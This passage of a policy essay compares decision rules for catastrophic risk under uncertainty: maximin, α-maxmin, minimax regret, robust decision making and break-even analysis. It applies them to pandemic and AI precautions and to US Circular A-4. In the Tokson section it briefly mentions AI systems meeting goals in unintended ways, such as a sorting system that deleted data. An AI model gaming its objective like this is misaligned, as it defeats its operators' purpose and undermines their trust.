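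This rule can also explain why people avoid the urn with unknown proportions of red and blue balls. If they think its share of red could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, their worst chance of winning is 40 percent whichever color they bet on, compared with 50 percent for the known urn. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the top of the range. An analyst who raises the top from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 reverses the decision about the precaution, even if hardly anyone believes the higher figure.

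Farber prefers a variant called α-maxmin, which also takes account of the best expected result. The worst result gets a weight of α (the Greek letter alpha) and the best gets 1 − α. An official who is entirely pessimistic sets α at 1, which gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In our example, the precaution is the better choice if

α/1,000 + (1 − α)/100,000 > 1/5,000,

which is true when α is above about 0.19. Farber likes this method because it requires only simple arithmetic and leaves the main value judgment, how pessimistic to be, to elected or appointed officials instead of hiding it in a technical model. However, α is as hard to justify as a subjective probability, and in this example it does the same job.

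The next table adds the results for a lower range, in which every probability is below the break-even point.

| Rule | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, both ends equally likely | Precaution | Nothing |
| Maximin | Nothing | Nothing |
| Minimax regret | Precaution | Precaution |
| Maxmin expected utility | Precaution | Nothing |
| α-maxmin | Precaution if α is above 0.19 | Nothing |

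Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, so they give the same answer for both ranges. This makes them poor rules when experts know enough to give a range. The other rules agree about the lower range. For the higher range, they show what people would have to believe, or how pessimistic they would have to be, to buy the precaution.

### Which worst case?

Maximin also depends on which disasters someone has thought of. Suppose the precaution is a ban on some kind of virus research, and it eliminates the risk of a $100 trillion laboratory accident. Maximin recommends the ban. Then an analyst points out that a natural pandemic could cost $150 trillion, and that only the banned research could produce a vaccine in time. Maximin now recommends allowing the research. If a colleague then imagines a laboratory accident that costs $200 trillion, maximin recommends the ban again. The recommendation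 has changed twice, although nobody has learned anything about how likely these events are.

Phillips-Robins gives several examples of choices where either option could lead to catastrophe. Missile defense might make a nuclear war less deadly or set off an escalation that causes one, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

Break-even analysis can, in principle, account for such risks. If the $10 billion precaution itself creates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $100 trillion loss, the break-even probability of the original danger doubles to 1 in 2,500 a year. If the risk it creates is more than half the original one, the precaution does more harm than good even if it is free.

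John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, recommended it only under three conditions. As Sunstein lists them, the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle for environmental policy on these conditions. He imagines a choice between an option that gives you either $100 or a bullet and one that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

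Sunstein objects that real precautions are rarely this cheap. Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions because the world can afford to cut emissions. But people do care about the cost, and cutting emissions may raise energy prices and increase poverty. Gardiner also applied his principle to genetically modified crops, an example Sunstein now finds badly out of date.

Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic, which avoids the absurdity of guarding against every imaginable disaster. But deciding that a threat is realistic involves judging its probability. Phillips-Robins argues that officials who can make this judgment might as well use it in a cost-benefit analysis. This goes slightly too far, since people can sometimes tell that a probability isn't negligible without knowing whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

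Economists have long objected that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. A regulator following it would reject a heart drug likely to save thousands of lives because of a 0.001 percent chance that the trials had missed a serious danger. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the probabilities are known, as in the drug example. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, when people have no probabilities, choosing the safer option doesn't show how they would treat a known risk of 0.001 percent. He accepts that the objection can succeed when officials have a range of probabilities that are all small. Since he also thinks pure uncertainty is rare, his defense of maximin applies to few real decisions.

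His own advice is to compare the stakes even without probabilities. He would follow maximin when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't cost too much. Cost matters because a society that spent heavily on every imaginable catastrophe could have nothing left for dangers that are very bad but not catastrophic, and 90 percent likely. A thousand precautions at $10 billion a year each would cost $10 trillion a year, about a third of US output.

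Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise. He adds that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." Excessive precautions are easier to accept when they mean a $10 billion program than when they mean a ban on a technology that might save millions of lives. He warns separately against ignoring such "miracles".

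### Testing policies against many assumptions

The rules so far take the list of options as given. Robust decision making, a method from the research organization RAND, is a way to improve the options themselves. Its aim is a policy that works acceptably under many different assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them. Farber describes a cycle:

1. Analysts propose several policies and list the assumptions they are unsure about.
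2. A computer model calculates how each policy would perform under each combination of assumptions. There may be a few hundred combinations or hundreds of thousands.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions under which a promising policy fails.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run the model again.

The process ends with a short list of policies and a description of the situations in which each would still fail.

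We can apply this to our example on a small scale. Suppose a starter program is also available, which costs $1 billion a year and reduces the risk by 20 percent. The table shows the expected annual cost of each policy, in billions of dollars, including the price of the program.

| Annual probability | Nothing | Starter program | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
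| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 81 | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 801 | 510 |

No policy is best in every row. The starter program comes within $1 billion of the best policy in the top three rows, but it does much worse than the full precaution in the bottom two, where the annual probability is 1 in 1,000 or more.

The analysts could therefore revise the plan so that the government would begin with the starter program and expand it into the full precaution if an agreed warning sign appeared, such as a near miss or a failed safety test. If the warning always came in time when the probability was 1 in 1,000 or higher, and never came when it was lower, this staged policy would be within $1 billion of the best policy in every row.

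The next round should test the assumption that a warning will come. If none comes, the staged policy never goes beyond the starter program, and at a probability of 1 in 100 its expected cost is $291 billion a year higher than that of the full precaution. The government now has a narrower question to answer, whether a high risk could develop without warning. Engineers and intelligence analysts may be able to help answer it, even if they can't estimate the probability of the catastrophe.

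A real analysis would also vary the size of the loss, the effect of each program and the delay before it starts working. But it can test only the assumptions that analysts put into the model. Analysts also must not treat the share of runs in which a policy succeeds as a probability. The full precaution is best in two of the five rows above, and adding five more rows with very low probabilities would make that two out of ten without changing the danger. Someone still has to judge which of the remaining failures are plausible enough to spend money preventing.

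### Prevention that pays for itself

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They propose a set of US programs against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The programs include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety.

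Their calculation concerns catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The world's population is below 9 billion, so they give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. They assume the programs would lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation uses, $7 million, the benefit is

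181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

To be cautious, they assume that the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7 percent a year. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. This result doesn't depend on placing any value on future generations, and about 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive.

The weakest estimate is that the programs would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment about many possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The thought experiment explains what the estimate means but gives little reason to believe it.

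Whether the programs are worth their cost depends heavily on the total risk, as a break-even analysis shows. Under Shulman and Thornley's other assumptions, the programs have to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at around 1.85 percent for the decade, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. The programs would then have to remove only about 3 percent of it, which seems modest. If the total risk is really 0.1 percent, they would have to remove about 60 percent of it. If it is below 0.06 percent, they could not break even on the benefits counted here, however well they worked.

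A footnote in the same paper contains a better argument. It cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the proposed pandemic programs would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which is a chance of about 1 percent a year, so the programs would have to prevent only one in five to achieve that reduction.

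One event in a century leaves the annual probability uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. If the probability were as low as 0.2 percent, the programs would have to prevent every such pandemic to break even, but there would then be only an 18 percent chance of seeing any in a hundred years. The argument does not depend on a forecast of an unprecedented disaster, and any protection against one would be an extra benefit.

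Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasts of extinction as a basis for policy, similarly prefer AI policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be small. In our example, if the precaution also brought $8 billion a year in everyday benefits, its net cost would be $2 billion and its break-even probability would fall to 1 in 25,000. With $10 billion a year in such benefits, it would cover its cost even if the catastrophe were impossible.

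Choosing policies that would pay for themselves even without a catastrophe is a good way to decide what to do first, because people who disagree about the risk can support the same policy. It doesn't help with a precaution whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe. If that precaution is expensive and the danger is real, a government that uses only this approach will do too little.

### The case for maximin on AI

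In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an essay on the legal website Lawfare, the law professor Tokson (2024) disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that governments should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson argues that this principle, applied consistently, would rule out a large share of existing laws. Governments already regulate in response to climate change and pandemics, although nobody can calculate those risks exactly.

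Tokson also thinks AI forecasts have more support than the critics say. People can estimate separately how likely researchers are to build superintelligent AI, how likely it is to have goals that conflict with ours, and how likely it would then be to wipe us out. The evidence includes AI's past progress, the many cases in which AI systems have met a goal in an unintended way, such as a system trained to sort data that learned to delete it, and the harm that humans have done to less capable species.

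These examples are relevant, but they don't provide the numbers. We can't infer from the bad behavior of some systems whether the chance that a superintelligent one would behave badly is 5 or 50 percent, and multiplying three such guesses gives another guess. Tokson also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts reportedly gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median was 5 percent, so at most half of the respondents could have given 10 percent or more.

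The essay concludes that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, and it supports a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. But strict maximin would not justify these requirements, because they would only reduce the risk. The worst case would still be possible, and society would also have paid for the rules. Tokson argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, but accepts that it might not be if it prevented more benefit than harm. This argument is more persuasive because it is closer to a rough cost-benefit analysis than to maximin.

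The essay's main point, that uncertainty about a danger is not by itself a reason to do nothing, still holds. But uncertainty does not justify adopting every rule that might help. A requirement to test models before release and a ban on developing them may address the same danger, but they have very different costs and break-even probabilities.

### What US agencies have to do

In the United States, the main guidance for analyzing new regulations is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued it in 2003, replaced it in 2023, and reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025. A White House list of OMB memoranda includes that reversal and shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026.

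The 2003 text therefore applies again. When agencies can't estimate the relative likelihood of different outcomes, it allows them to present a range of plausible scenarios, along with any information that might indicate which is most likely. It suggests considering more research before making a rule, and even deferring the decision, though it notes that delay has costs. When agencies can't quantify important benefits or costs, it also recommends break-even analysis, which it calls "threshold analysis".

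Farber criticized the text for giving no advice on how to construct the scenarios and little on how to use them. He wanted OMB to tell agencies about methods such as α-maxmin and robust decision making, and to have them explain which they chose and why. He didn't claim any one method was best. Phillips-Robins proposed adding explicit guidance on catastrophic and extinction risks, with cost-benefit analysis as the starting point. Both made their proposals in 2022, when the 2003 text was also in force.

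The reversal matters for catastrophes partly because the two versions treat risk differently. According to Febrizio, Hay and Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version dropped the older default assumption of risk neutrality, under which a certain loss of $10 billion is as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion. The 2023 version instead assumed that people are averse to risk, and set η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem, at 1.4.

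This can change a decision. If the $100 trillion catastrophe cut everyone's consumption by 90 percent for a year, an η of 1.4 would make it count for about 4.2 times its dollar cost. The break-even probability of our precaution would fall from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 21,000. An agency that thought the probability was 1 in 10,000 would buy the precaution under the 2023 approach and reject it under the 2003 default.

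Phillips-Robins points out that the circular also covers only formal rulemaking. Many decisions that affect catastrophic risks, such as setting the conditions for funding research on dangerous pathogens and the safety procedures for nuclear weapons, are made outside that process.
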